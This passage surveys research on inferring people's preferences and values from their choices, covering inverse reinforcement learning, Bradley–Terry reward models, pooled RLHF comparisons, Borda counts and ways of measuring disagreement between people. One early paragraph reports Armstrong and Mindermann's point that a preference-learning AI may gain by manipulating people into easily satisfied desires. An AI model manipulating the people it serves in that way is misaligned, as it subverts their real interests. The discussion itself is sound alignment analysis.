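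But people don't always agree on why someone made a choice or whether it was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choices were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Two observers who disagree about whether a choice was a mistake will draw different conclusions about the values behind it.

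Armstrong is optimistic that we can find out which assumptions people share and give them to a computer. A commenter on his post objects that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as values, since we would have to infer them from behaviour too. Armstrong agrees that identifying them is no easier, but thinks we can make progress by looking inside the mind.

He and Mindermann illustrate this with two programs that could play Alice's hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both call, but the code shows that one is trying to win and the other to lose. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only behaviour. But we need to know what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to establish for a brain. When someone imagines what another person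 wants, for instance, their brain represents both people's wants, and a commenter notes that we would have to tell these apart.

Deciding what counts as a mistake becomes more important if an AI system can influence people. Suppose someone sees a manipulative advert and buys the product. A system that assumes people always act on their values will infer that the person wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a system that gives this explanation a low probability may expect to gain by manipulating people, if it can give them desires that are easy enough to satisfy.

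Researchers often list the possible mistakes in advance and estimate them together with the preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for language models playing three games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's. They allowed for five departures from perfect planning: caring less about later consequences, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating earlier moves, and occasionally choosing at random. Allowing for these departures predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and behavioral models fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

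Good predictions do not show that Abels and colleagues separated preferences from mistakes correctly, because a different division could predict the same choices. They could also compare the preferences they inferred with the priorities they had instructed the language models to hold, a check that is rarely available with people. The two broadly matched, though the match varied somewhat between priorities, models and games. This check is imperfect because a language model may not adopt the priorities it is given.

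### Learning from tasks with a known goal

When we know the goal of a task, we can also watch people do it to learn how they plan, and then use that to infer their goals elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested methods that learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. One method learned from tasks with known rewards, and another started with a planner that is close to rational and adjusted it to fit observed behavior. They concluded that learning biases this way faces significant practical difficulties.

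The same idea applies to beliefs. Suppose we watch Alice play against strangers and are confident that she wants their money, so winning is worth 1 point to her and losing is worth −1. If she calls 69% of the time with a hand like this one, the expected utility of calling must be 0.8, and she must think she has a 90% chance of winning. This suggests that she trusts the odds more than her opponents' manner. If she judges Bob the same way, calling his bet shows she wants money.

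*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that econometricians try to infer people's rewards, discount rates and beliefs from the same records of their decisions, by assuming that people maximise expected reward. This assumption gives them a known planner. We also needed one in the example of Alice, where we worked out her beliefs by assuming that she plans well and that we know how noisy her choices are.

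We can infer someone's beliefs from choices where their goal is known and use those beliefs to interpret other choices, but this can go wrong in two ways. We may be mistaken about the goal, since Alice might enjoy bluffing strangers at poker more than taking their money. Her beliefs may also not carry over to games with Bob, whom she might know well enough to tell when he has a good hand. Biases may not carry over either. We could pay a runner to get up early for a month and measure how often she fails, but people may resist sleepiness differently for money than for their health.

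### Judging outcomes instead of actions

People can also judge what happens to someone else. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider choices between two short clips of a robot moving around, which they call partial trajectories. The clips show what happened as well as what the robot did, so the choice can reveal whether a person thinks things are going well. With this method, we therefore have more than the person's own actions to go on.

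Beliefs affect these choices too. Suppose a person wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly, and the robot loses 1 point for each step. In clip A the robot takes one step left, away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Most people would prefer B, although the robot loses more points. But someone who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right might prefer A, because they would expect the robot to reach the treasure sooner that way. A program that doesn't allow for this false belief may infer that the person highly values the left edge of the grid.

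Marklund and Van Roy deal with this by scoring each clip as

r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + V(s_T),

where the r terms are the rewards during the clip, s_T is the state in which it ends, and V is the person's own estimate of how well things will go from there. People then choose between clips as in the Bradley–Terry model. False beliefs then change V but leave r alone. We can see how this separates the two by considering clips that end in the same place. V is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards.

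They prove that this works under two assumptions. First, the person's preferences over endless futures must follow from some reward function. Second, the person must judge each clip by imagining how it would continue, always using the same picture of the future, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. If both assumptions hold, any r and V that fit all the person's preferences between clips include a reward function that correctly represents what the person wants, even if their picture of the future is completely wrong.

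The choice of clips still matters. If both clips in every pair started in the same place and the robot's moves never failed, potential shaping could shift points between r and V without changing any answer.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls, while the other thought that it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so put a high value on every corner. The method recovered the same reward function from both, even though their beliefs led them to make different choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large number for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when the simulated people's estimates of the future varied more from place to place,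 and faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same square.

The simulated people followed the formula exactly, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy also consider people who instead judge each move by comparing it with the best one available. If such people had false beliefs about the environment, all three of the paper's learning methods could recover the wrong reward.

Simpler methods that count only the rewards within a clip can also fail. Suppose one action is worth 0 points and another 0.5, but the clip with the worse action ends somewhere worth 1 point and the clip with the better action ends somewhere worth −1. The person picks the clip with the worse action 82% of the time. If enough comparisons are like this, a program that ignores V will conclude that the worse action is better. Marklund and Van Roy point to earlier experiments with human judges, in which the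 rewards learned by such a method included rewards that people expected to come later. This suggests that people look ahead, but it doesn't show that they follow the new formula.

Comparing clips doesn't fully avoid the planner problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. Someone who always picked the clip they liked less would give the same answers as someone with the opposite values. Marklund and Van Roy rule this out by assuming that people pick the clip they prefer more than half the time. Few people would dispute that, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

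### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

All of these methods need a model of how people choose, and no model will be exactly right. Suppose the runner goes back to sleep on 88% of mornings. A program that assumes she is noisily rational will estimate that sleeping is worth 2 points more to her than running. Another year of data would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate, because the model treats mistakes as random and she makes the same one nearly every day.

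In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all plans in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. A model is robust to a particular error if the inferred reward is certain to stay within a chosen distance of the true one.

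Some errors about how people choose are harmless. In their longer study of the problem, Skalse and Abate prove that a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank every plan correctly, because the error only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. If the program only needs to get the best plans right, it can tolerate much more error, as long as in every situation the person takes the best actions more often than the others and takes each of the others at least occasionally. The runner violates this condition every morning. By contrast, a program that assumes perfect choices tolerates essentially no error of any kind.

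Errors about the discount rate or about how the environment works are much more serious. However small the error, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Potential shaping helps explain why, because its bonus and later charge cancel only at the right discount rate. If the charge is 1,000 points and the program assumes a rate of 0.91 when the true rate is 0.90, a difference of 10 points remains. Since the charge can be any size, the remainder can be far larger than the rewards the person really cares about.

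Small errors in measuring behaviour can also have large effects on the preferences we infer. Suppose someone barely prefers the sea to the city and chooses it 50.1% of the time. If we estimate this as 49.9%, we will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can rule out errors like this. But they note that their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, and suggest excluding such cases.

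These are worst-case results, so we can't infer from them how large the error will usually be. Skalse and Abate cite other work which found that a program can sometimes fail catastrophically if it is wrong about which options a person knows about. For instance, a commuter who takes the bus because she has never heard of the tram might appear to dislike trams.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a range of biases from psychology. They found that modelling a person's biases wrongly can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. They also found that biases can help us infer preferences if we know about them. For example, if two prizes are close to a dangerous hole, a rational person stays away whichever prize they prefer, so we learn nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the prize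 they value more, which reveals their preference.

A rough model can be good enough to make useful recommendations. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. This improvement does not show what drivers value, because a driver who takes a slow road out of habit can leave the same record as one who enjoys the view.

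## Differences between people that pooled comparisons hide

So far we have mostly tried to recover the values of one person. Developers usually train chatbots on answers from many people, and pooling those answers hides differences between people even if everyone plans well and makes no systematic mistakes.

Suppose patients in two towns compare frank, balanced and gentle drafts of a message about a test result. In the first town, nobody much minds which draft they get. Everyone scores all three at 0 and picks at random, so every draft wins half its comparisons. In the second town, half the patients score the frank draft at 2, the balanced one at 0 and the gentle one at −2, while the other half reverse those scores. Patients who prefer frankness pick the frank draft over the balanced one 88% of the time, and the rest pick it 12% of the time, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also averages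 to 50%, so the pooled results are the same in both towns.

A scalar reward model trained on either town's answers gives all three drafts the same score, which is accurate for everyone in the first town but nobody in the second. If a developer let patients choose the tone themselves instead of sending everyone the balanced draft, patients in the first town would gain nothing, while each patient in the second would gain 2 points. Pooled comparisons would not reveal this difference, however many were collected.

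### What one score learns from a mixed crowd

All three drafts have the same average score in both towns, so the model at least gets the averages right. Often it doesn't, because of how Bradley–Terry scores respond to the data. If an answer wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. The best fit is the one where these match for every answer y:

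average over rivals y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over rivals y′ of P(y beats y′).

The left side rises with the score r(y), so the answers with the highest win rates get the highest scores. The right side is the *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted as a voting rule in the 18th century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to Zermelo, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models follow it only roughly. It also explains Xing's example, in which B came first because it won so often against C.

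The Borda winner can differ from the answer with the highest average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of reader score summaries of different lengths. The last row shows how often each summary beats the other two if readers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
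|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reader who loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader who slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest win rate. Two types of reader prefer it to the short summary by 1 point, and one type prefers the short summary by 3 points, so the short summary is ahead by 1 point in total. But a 1-point preference moves a reader's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a 3-point preference moves them only 45. The two mild preferences add up to 46 percentage points, slightly more than the strong one's 45. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general pattern, in which the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

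A better analysis of the same votes would not help. A second population of identical readers, who all score the medium summary at 0.013 and the other two at zero, would produce exactly the same win rates for every pair, but for them medium does have the highest average score. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons whenever there are at least two answers and two types of person, and people's choices vary smoothly with their scores.

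Some people may prefer the Borda winner anyway. Halpern and colleagues note that it tends to be a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which may suit a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer. The usual objection is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average on the grounds that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the data. The free constant in each person's scores helps explain this, since if we tried to help whoever was worst off, adding 100 to one person's scores could change who that was without changing any choice.

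Averaging people's scores requires a point to mean the same thing for everyone. We measure points by how consistently people choose, but someone may choose consistently because they care a lot or because they read carefully. If we treat both as strong preferences, careful readers count for more in the average.

The scores also depend on which pairs people compare, and this can change which answer comes first. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of a population scores three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half scores them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. It also wins the Borda count if the third answer makes up 2% of the comparison pool, but the first answer wins if that share rises to 4%. A chatbot could cause such a change just by producing more paraphrases of the third answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common in text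 that language models generate, and hard to remove.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each group's scores from how often its members chose each option, and calculated the Borda rankings that different comparison pools would produce. Changing the pool could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. When people were asked how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, the Borda ranking put the third of four options first, although it wasn't the favourite of any political group. These results depend on the choice model, because respondents picked from a list and never compared pairs.

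### Asking people to choose among three

We could tell the two towns apart by showing each patient all three drafts and asking for the best one. Under the version of the Bradley–Terry model for several options, an option's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. In the first town, each draft gets a third of the votes. In the second, the frank and gentle drafts get 44% each and the balanced one gets only 12%, because neither camp likes it best. If the camps were half as far apart, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the balanced draft would get 24%. We can therefore learn both that the town is divided and how deeply from one answer per patient.

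Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) make this point more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each person scores answers by a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary from person to person. If each person answers only one pairwise comparison, the distribution of weights can't be determined, even with data from infinitely many people. Their proof uses a population like the second town, in which half the people have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, so every comparison splits 50–50 whatever the weights are.

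One choice among three options from each person does identify the distribution. This follows from a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012, which needs several assumptions:

- People choose according to the model above, with a weighted sum of known features.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
- The features of the options vary freely in every direction, including cases where the options are all nearly alike.
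- The options that a person sees have nothing to do with that person's weights.

The last assumption holds if developers assign questions at random. It probably fails if people write their own questions, since patients who want frankness may ask about different things than other patients do. The first assumption is also hard to meet, because we have to know which features matter before we can learn how much they matter to different people.

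Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, and an algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a separate language model for each type. When users chose among three options, the best model for each of the two opposite personalities correctly predicted 58% of that personality's preferences. When they chose between two, the figures were 52% and 55%. Models trained on much more data, with each user's personality known, reached 76% and 77%. The third option helped, but estimating a distribution from a limited sample is much harder than identifying it with unlimited data.

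*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using features. It assumes that people's scores for a fixed set of options follow a multivariate normal distribution, so people who like one option may tend to like or dislike another. Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations, but choices among three options can reveal both the correlations and the average scores, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a limited set of options but not for every response a chatbot might write.

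On real data the gains in prediction were small. In one set of sushi rankings, a model that learned correlations from three-way choices predicted 68% of people's preferences between two held-out items, compared with 66% for a model without correlations. On film and joke ratings the two did about equally well. But the correlations changed which sushi the models selected for a two-item menu. The simpler model selected two kinds of tuna, while the other selected one tuna and sea urchin, which divides people but tends to appeal to those who like tuna less. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that more people had their favourite on the second menu.

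Like pairwise votes, one three-way choice per patient can't show whether patients disagree with each other or are each torn between the options. This is one reason *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proposes asking the same person the same question more than once.

### Asking each person two questions

We can also keep the pairwise format and ask each person more than one question. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what one and two comparisons per person reveal. They again assume that people score answers by a weighted sum of features, and they represent each person's weights as an arrow of length one, called a *value vector*. If the features are frankness and warmth, the arrow of someone who cares only about frankness points along the frankness axis, and the arrow of someone who cares about both equally points halfway between the axes.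 In the main version of the model, people never make mistakes, and the researcher can ask about any combination of differences, such as an answer that is much franker and slightly colder than the other.

One comparison per person is enough to find the average of these arrows. Each question can also be drawn as an arrow, pointing from one answer to the other. A person picks the answer the question's arrow points towards whenever that arrow lies within 90 degrees of their own. If we ask questions in every direction equally often, the arrows of the questions a person answers this way fill the half of the circle centred on that person's arrow. The average of these question arrows therefore points in the direction of the person's values, and its length is the same for everyone. Averaging over questions and people together then gives the average of people's value arrows, multiplied by a known constant.

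The average vector is enough to find the answer with the highest average score, but it doesn't show how much people differ. If half the population has one vector and the other half has its opposite, the average is zero and every question splits 50–50, whatever the two vectors are. A developer who wanted to avoid answers that please some people and displease others could not then identify those answers.

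Asking each person a second question reveals differences that pooled comparisons hide. Suppose everyone in one population cares only about frankness, but half want more of it and half want less. In another population, everyone cares only about warmth, with the same split. We ask each person to choose between A and B, where A is much franker and slightly warmer, and then between C and D, where C is much franker and slightly colder. Both populations split 50–50 on both questions. But people in the first population pick either A and C or B and D, while people in the second pick either A and D or B and C. We can tell the populations apart only if we know which answers came from the same person.

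Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify any distribution of value vectors in full. Statisticians describe distributions by their *moments*, starting with the mean and the spread. One answer per person determines all the odd-numbered moments, which change sign if everyone's values are reversed, but not the even-numbered ones, such as the spread, which stay the same. We can build each even-numbered moment from products of two odd-numbered quantities, and a pair of answers from one person lets us estimate those products. By a related theorem, one graded answer per person, which records whether a preference is strong, is also enough in nearly all cases.

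The mean and the spread can be estimated from fairly few people. For either, the number proven to be enough grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes about four times as many people. For the fourth moment, a finer detail of the distribution, the number proven to be enough grows with the fourteenth power of the number of features if each person answers two questions, and with the square if each person answers four. These are upper limits, so fewer people might be enough, but estimating the full distribution is probably infeasible for language models, which represent text with hundreds or thousands of features.

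### Why one theorem finds the average and another rules it out

Shirali and colleagues prove that we cannot learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, but Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average. Both are correct because Ge and colleagues make three assumptions that Shirali and colleagues do not.

The most important assumption is that every value vector has length one. Suppose frankness is the only feature, and 60% of people pick the franker answer. If every weight is either 1 or −1, the average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the franker answer is better on average. If the minority could have a weight of −3, the votes would be the same, but the average would be 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the franker answer would be worse on average. The assumption rules out the second case. The problem in the earlier summary example arose because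 some readers loved short summaries while others only slightly preferred medium ones, and fixing the length greatly limits such differences in strength.

Ge and colleagues fix the length because rankings do not reveal the scale of a person's utilities. Fixing the length is reasonable if we want everyone to count equally, but that is a decision about fairness, not something we can learn from the data. It treats a person who feels strongly about everything like a person who hardly cares about anything, as long as their weights are in the same proportions.

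They also assume that scores are a weighted sum of features. Without this, a person's score for one answer could be unrelated to their scores for the others, and we would learn nothing about other pairs by asking about one. Finally, they assume that the researcher can ask about any combination of features. If we could only compare answers that differed only in frankness, someone who cares about nothing else would pick the franker answer every time, but so would someone who cares mostly about warmth and a little about frankness. We would learn whether each person prefers more or less frankness, but not how much it matters to them relative to other features.

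To use the theorem, a developer would therefore need features that capture what people care about and a way to write pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of those features. Ge and colleagues describe writing such pairs as an engineering challenge and leave open what we can learn when the range of questions is limited. Other researchers drop the fixed length and collect a different signal. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), for example, recovers the average from anonymous choices by also recording how long people take to choose.

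### Measuring disagreement

Sometimes we only need to know how much people disagree about a particular option, not what everyone's values are. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) works out how many options people have to compare at once for us to calculate various measures of disagreement. It assumes that each person can rank all the options.

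The simplest measure, the *agreement index*, needs only comparisons between pairs of options. It is 0 if every comparison splits evenly and 1 if every comparison is unanimous, so it is 0 in both of our towns. Two other measures need choices among three options. *Rank variance* is how much an option's position varies across people's rankings. *Divisiveness* is calculated by splitting people, for each rival, into those who prefer the option and those who prefer the rival, then comparing how highly the two groups rank the option overall. The table shows all three measures for one option out of 15, in four populations that Ouaguenouni and colleagues constructed.

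| Where people rank the option | Agreement index | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions equally common | 0 | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half first, half last | 0 | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 0.12 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest in the middle | 0 | 18.7 | 5.3 |

Rank variance and divisiveness both detect the population that is split in half, but the agreement index does not. If 5% of people love an option and everyone else ranks it last, its rank variance is low because most people agree about it, but its divisiveness is as high as in the evenly split population. Divisiveness is therefore the better measure for someone worried about small minorities.

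Neither measure separates the first population from the last, although most people in the last one rank the option exactly in the middle. *Kurtosis*, which reflects how common extreme positions are, could tell them apart, but it requires choices among five options. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that larger sets can always help, because for any set size, two populations can give identical answers for all sets up to that size but different answers for sets with one more option.

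Pairwise comparisons are enough if we can make a strong assumption about the population, but the choice of assumption can decide the answer. Suppose every comparison between the frank, balanced and gentle drafts splits 50–50. If preferences are *single-peaked*, each patient has a favourite point on the scale from frank to gentle and likes drafts less the further they are from it. Only patients whose favourite is the frank draft would then prefer it to the balanced one, so they must make up half the town. The same reasoning applies to the gentle draft, so the town must consist of two opposed camps. If everyone's rankings instead follow one *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, all three drafts must have the same score. Every order must then be equally common, so the town has no camps.

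### What it costs to link a person's answers

Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't record which answers came from the same person. Attaching the same random code to two answers would link them without names, which would be enough for the theorem on pairs of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much preferences vary and adjust the chatbot's training accordingly. In a small simulation, this moved the chatbot's behaviour closer to what was best on average, though the adjustment is approximate.

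With more information about people, developers can target the average directly. Suppose a panel with one reader of each type compares the medium and short summaries, and we count only unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous verdict depend on the sum of the readers' preferences, which favours the short summary by 1 point. Unanimous panels therefore pick it 73% of the time, as they should if the aim is to follow the average. But only about 9% of panels are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any method that trains a chatbot directly on panels' verdicts, and is sure to reach the best average with enough data, has to discard every panel whose readers disagree. Developers can avoid this waste by averaging the scores of separate reward models, one for each type, but they then have to train and store all of them.

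The benefit may be modest. Shirali and colleagues used real chatbot conversations and simulated three types of user, each preferring a different reply length. A reward model trained on anonymous answers agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed on 93.9%. Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls to simulate users from four countries, then sorted the users into types based on 32 linked answers from each. This predicted preferences better than a single model for everyone did for Britain and Pakistan, but slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico.

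Collecting many answers from each person is feasible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median participant made 67 comparisons. The researchers asked participants to judge by their own opinions and to leave out personal information, so that nobody could trace the data back to an individual. Removing names may not be enough, because a long record of someone's opinions can itself help identify them. The risk is much smaller with two linked answers per person than with 67, but two answers reveal little about any one person, even if they reveal a lot about the population.

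Three-way choices avoid the privacy problem, since Ouaguenouni and colleagues need only the share of people who pick each option, but everyone has to read a third answer. Some developers already require this extra reading when they ask people to rank several answers at once. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, these developers often split the rankings into separate pairs before training, which loses the information that the third answer provided.

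## Several values within one person

The methods for telling people apart either give each person one overall score or assume we already know which features people care about. Without that knowledge, no number of overall choices can show which values a person holds or how much weight they give each one.

### Splitting a score

Suppose a person's overall score for an answer is a weighted sum of two values:

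r = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the answer's points for honesty and kindness, and w₁ and w₂ are the person's weights. In shorter notation, r = w·v. Now take any invertible matrix M, which is a change of axes that we can undo. Treating w as a row and v as a column,

w·v = (wM⁻¹)·(Mv).

The new values Mv and weights wM⁻¹ give every answer the same score as before. There are infinitely many such matrices M, so the score can be split into values and weights in infinitely many ways.

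Some of the new values have natural interpretations. For example, we could call honesty plus kindness "consideration", and honesty minus kindness "bluntness". The table shows four answers, scored first on honesty and kindness, then on these two new values.

| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Consideration | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
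| D | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

A patient who gives honesty and kindness a weight of 1 each scores the answers at 4, 3, 2 and 6. A patient who cares only about consideration and gives bluntness no weight scores them the same way. The first patient has two values that can conflict and the second has one, but they make the same choices with the same probabilities.

Even a change of units affects the weights. If we award twice as many points for honesty, we have to halve its weight to keep the scores the same. So the claim that honesty matters twice as much to her as kindness has no meaning until we define a point of each.

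### What other people's scores add

With only one person's scores, we can't show that the person has more than one value, because we can always treat the overall score as a single value with a weight of 1. We learn more by comparing people with different weights. Here are the scores of three patients who all care about honesty and kindness.

| Patient's weights (honesty, kindness) | A | B | C | D |
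|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

One value can't explain the first two rows, because the second is not a stretched or shifted copy of the first. But three times the first row minus the second gives the third, so two values are enough for all three patients. If the same held for thousands of patients and answers, we could be fairly confident that two values account for their choices.

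We still wouldn't know which two values are involved. Consideration and bluntness also reproduce the whole table, with weights of 1 and 0 for the first patient, 1.5 and 0.5 for the second, and 1.5 and −0.5 for the third. Two is also the smallest number of values that works, and there could be more. If the ratio between how much people care about kindness and how much they care about politeness is the same for everyone, the two will look like one value.

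*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) states a general result for models that give each user separate weights on a shared set of values: unlimited data can identify each user's overall scores and the space the values span, but not the individual values. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) has a related theorem about factors that matter to everyone. If people share no irrelevant factors, a program can separate the shared factors from the rest, but it recovers them only up to an invertible transformation, so they may still be mixed with each other.

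Assuming that nobody gives a value a negative weight would rule out some mixtures, such as consideration and bluntness, because the third patient counts bluntness against an answer. But people sometimes dislike what others like. Eldagla and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could be opposed and fitted models with a single shared value. A model that allowed only positive weights predicted 51% of choices, about as well as guessing, while one that also allowed negative weights predicted 89%.

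Counting the values is harder with real data, because differences between people's weights have to show up in their choices. Eldagla and colleagues looked for such differences among about 1,000 people in PRISM, an international dataset of chatbot feedback, and 200 people in Community Alignment. In both datasets, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to somebody else. Other tests showed that the method can work. In one test on the simulated users, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that the method could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the model represents differently.

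People may also have had little chance to reveal their values. The weight a person gives a value affects their choice only if the two answers differ on that value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared people with 21 language models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. People varied widely on both scales, even within the United States, but the models' answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. If both answers lean the same way, a traditional reader and a secular one may well choose between them on style. This might explain part of the null result for PRISM, which also had much less data on each person.

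### Asking about one value at a time

To find out which values people hold, we can name some and ask about each separately. A patient sees two answers and says which is more honest, which is kinder, and which is better overall. If the patient says A is more honest than D, then consideration can't be what the patient means by honesty, because consideration ranks D above A. With enough questions like this, we can rule out every mixture that ranks answers differently from honesty.

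A person's rankings of options on each value do not fully determine how they trade those values off. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example, restated here with the frank, balanced and gentle drafts. A patient ranks the drafts in that order for honesty and in the reverse order for kindness, but overall prefers the frank draft, then the gentle one, then the balanced one. Suppose the frank draft scores 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and the gentle draft the opposite. If the balanced draft scores 0.3 for each, weights of 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on kindness fit the patient's overall ranking, giving the frank draft 0.6, the gentle draft 0.4 and the balanced draft 0.3. If the balanced draft instead scores 0.3 for honesty and 0.7 for kindness, no weights fit, because preferring frank to gentle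 requires more weight on honesty than on kindness, while preferring gentle to balanced requires the opposite.

Both sets of points fit everything the patient said about honesty and kindness, and only the overall ranking rules one out, so researchers need to learn the points and the weights together. Even then, more than one set of weights may fit. With 0.3 points for each value, any weight on honesty between 0.5 and 0.7 gives the same overall ranking. Ratings of how much more honest one draft is than another would narrow this range, and so would noisy answers, because both also carry information about the gaps between drafts.

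The units remain arbitrary, but once we have identified the values, we can still say how much each contributed to a choice. For the patient with equal weights, A's extra honesty added 2 points and its lower kindness subtracted 1. These amounts stay the same however we measure honesty.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the approach on 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and how often the trains ran. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort. They used the timetable and the fare to work out which route served each value better, without asking anyone. The faster route was better for time and the cheaper one for money. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where neither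 route was better on both counts, the program could rank either one as more comfortable.

With one set of weights for everyone, the model matched 81% of the average traveller's choices and all the value comparisons that the researchers had specified, but it put virtually all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this happened because comfort was undefined in some cases, so the model could rate a route as more comfortable whenever that helped to explain a choice. We therefore can't conclude that Swiss travellers care about little except comfort. When one value is defined more loosely than the others, a model can use it to explain choices that the others don't.

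Sorting travellers into three groups raised the match to 84.5%. The groups mostly valued comfort (about 262 travellers), time (88) and money (38). Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the money group but 8% of the sample. The program had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip, so these patterns are some evidence that the groups reflect real differences.

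Naming the values made the model fit the choices less well. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no named values matched 96% of choices, though a flexible model may achieve some of that by memorising the data. The ordinary model's scores agreed with the comparisons for time, money and comfort about half the time or less. Much of what it used to fit the choices was therefore something other than a weighted sum of the three values.

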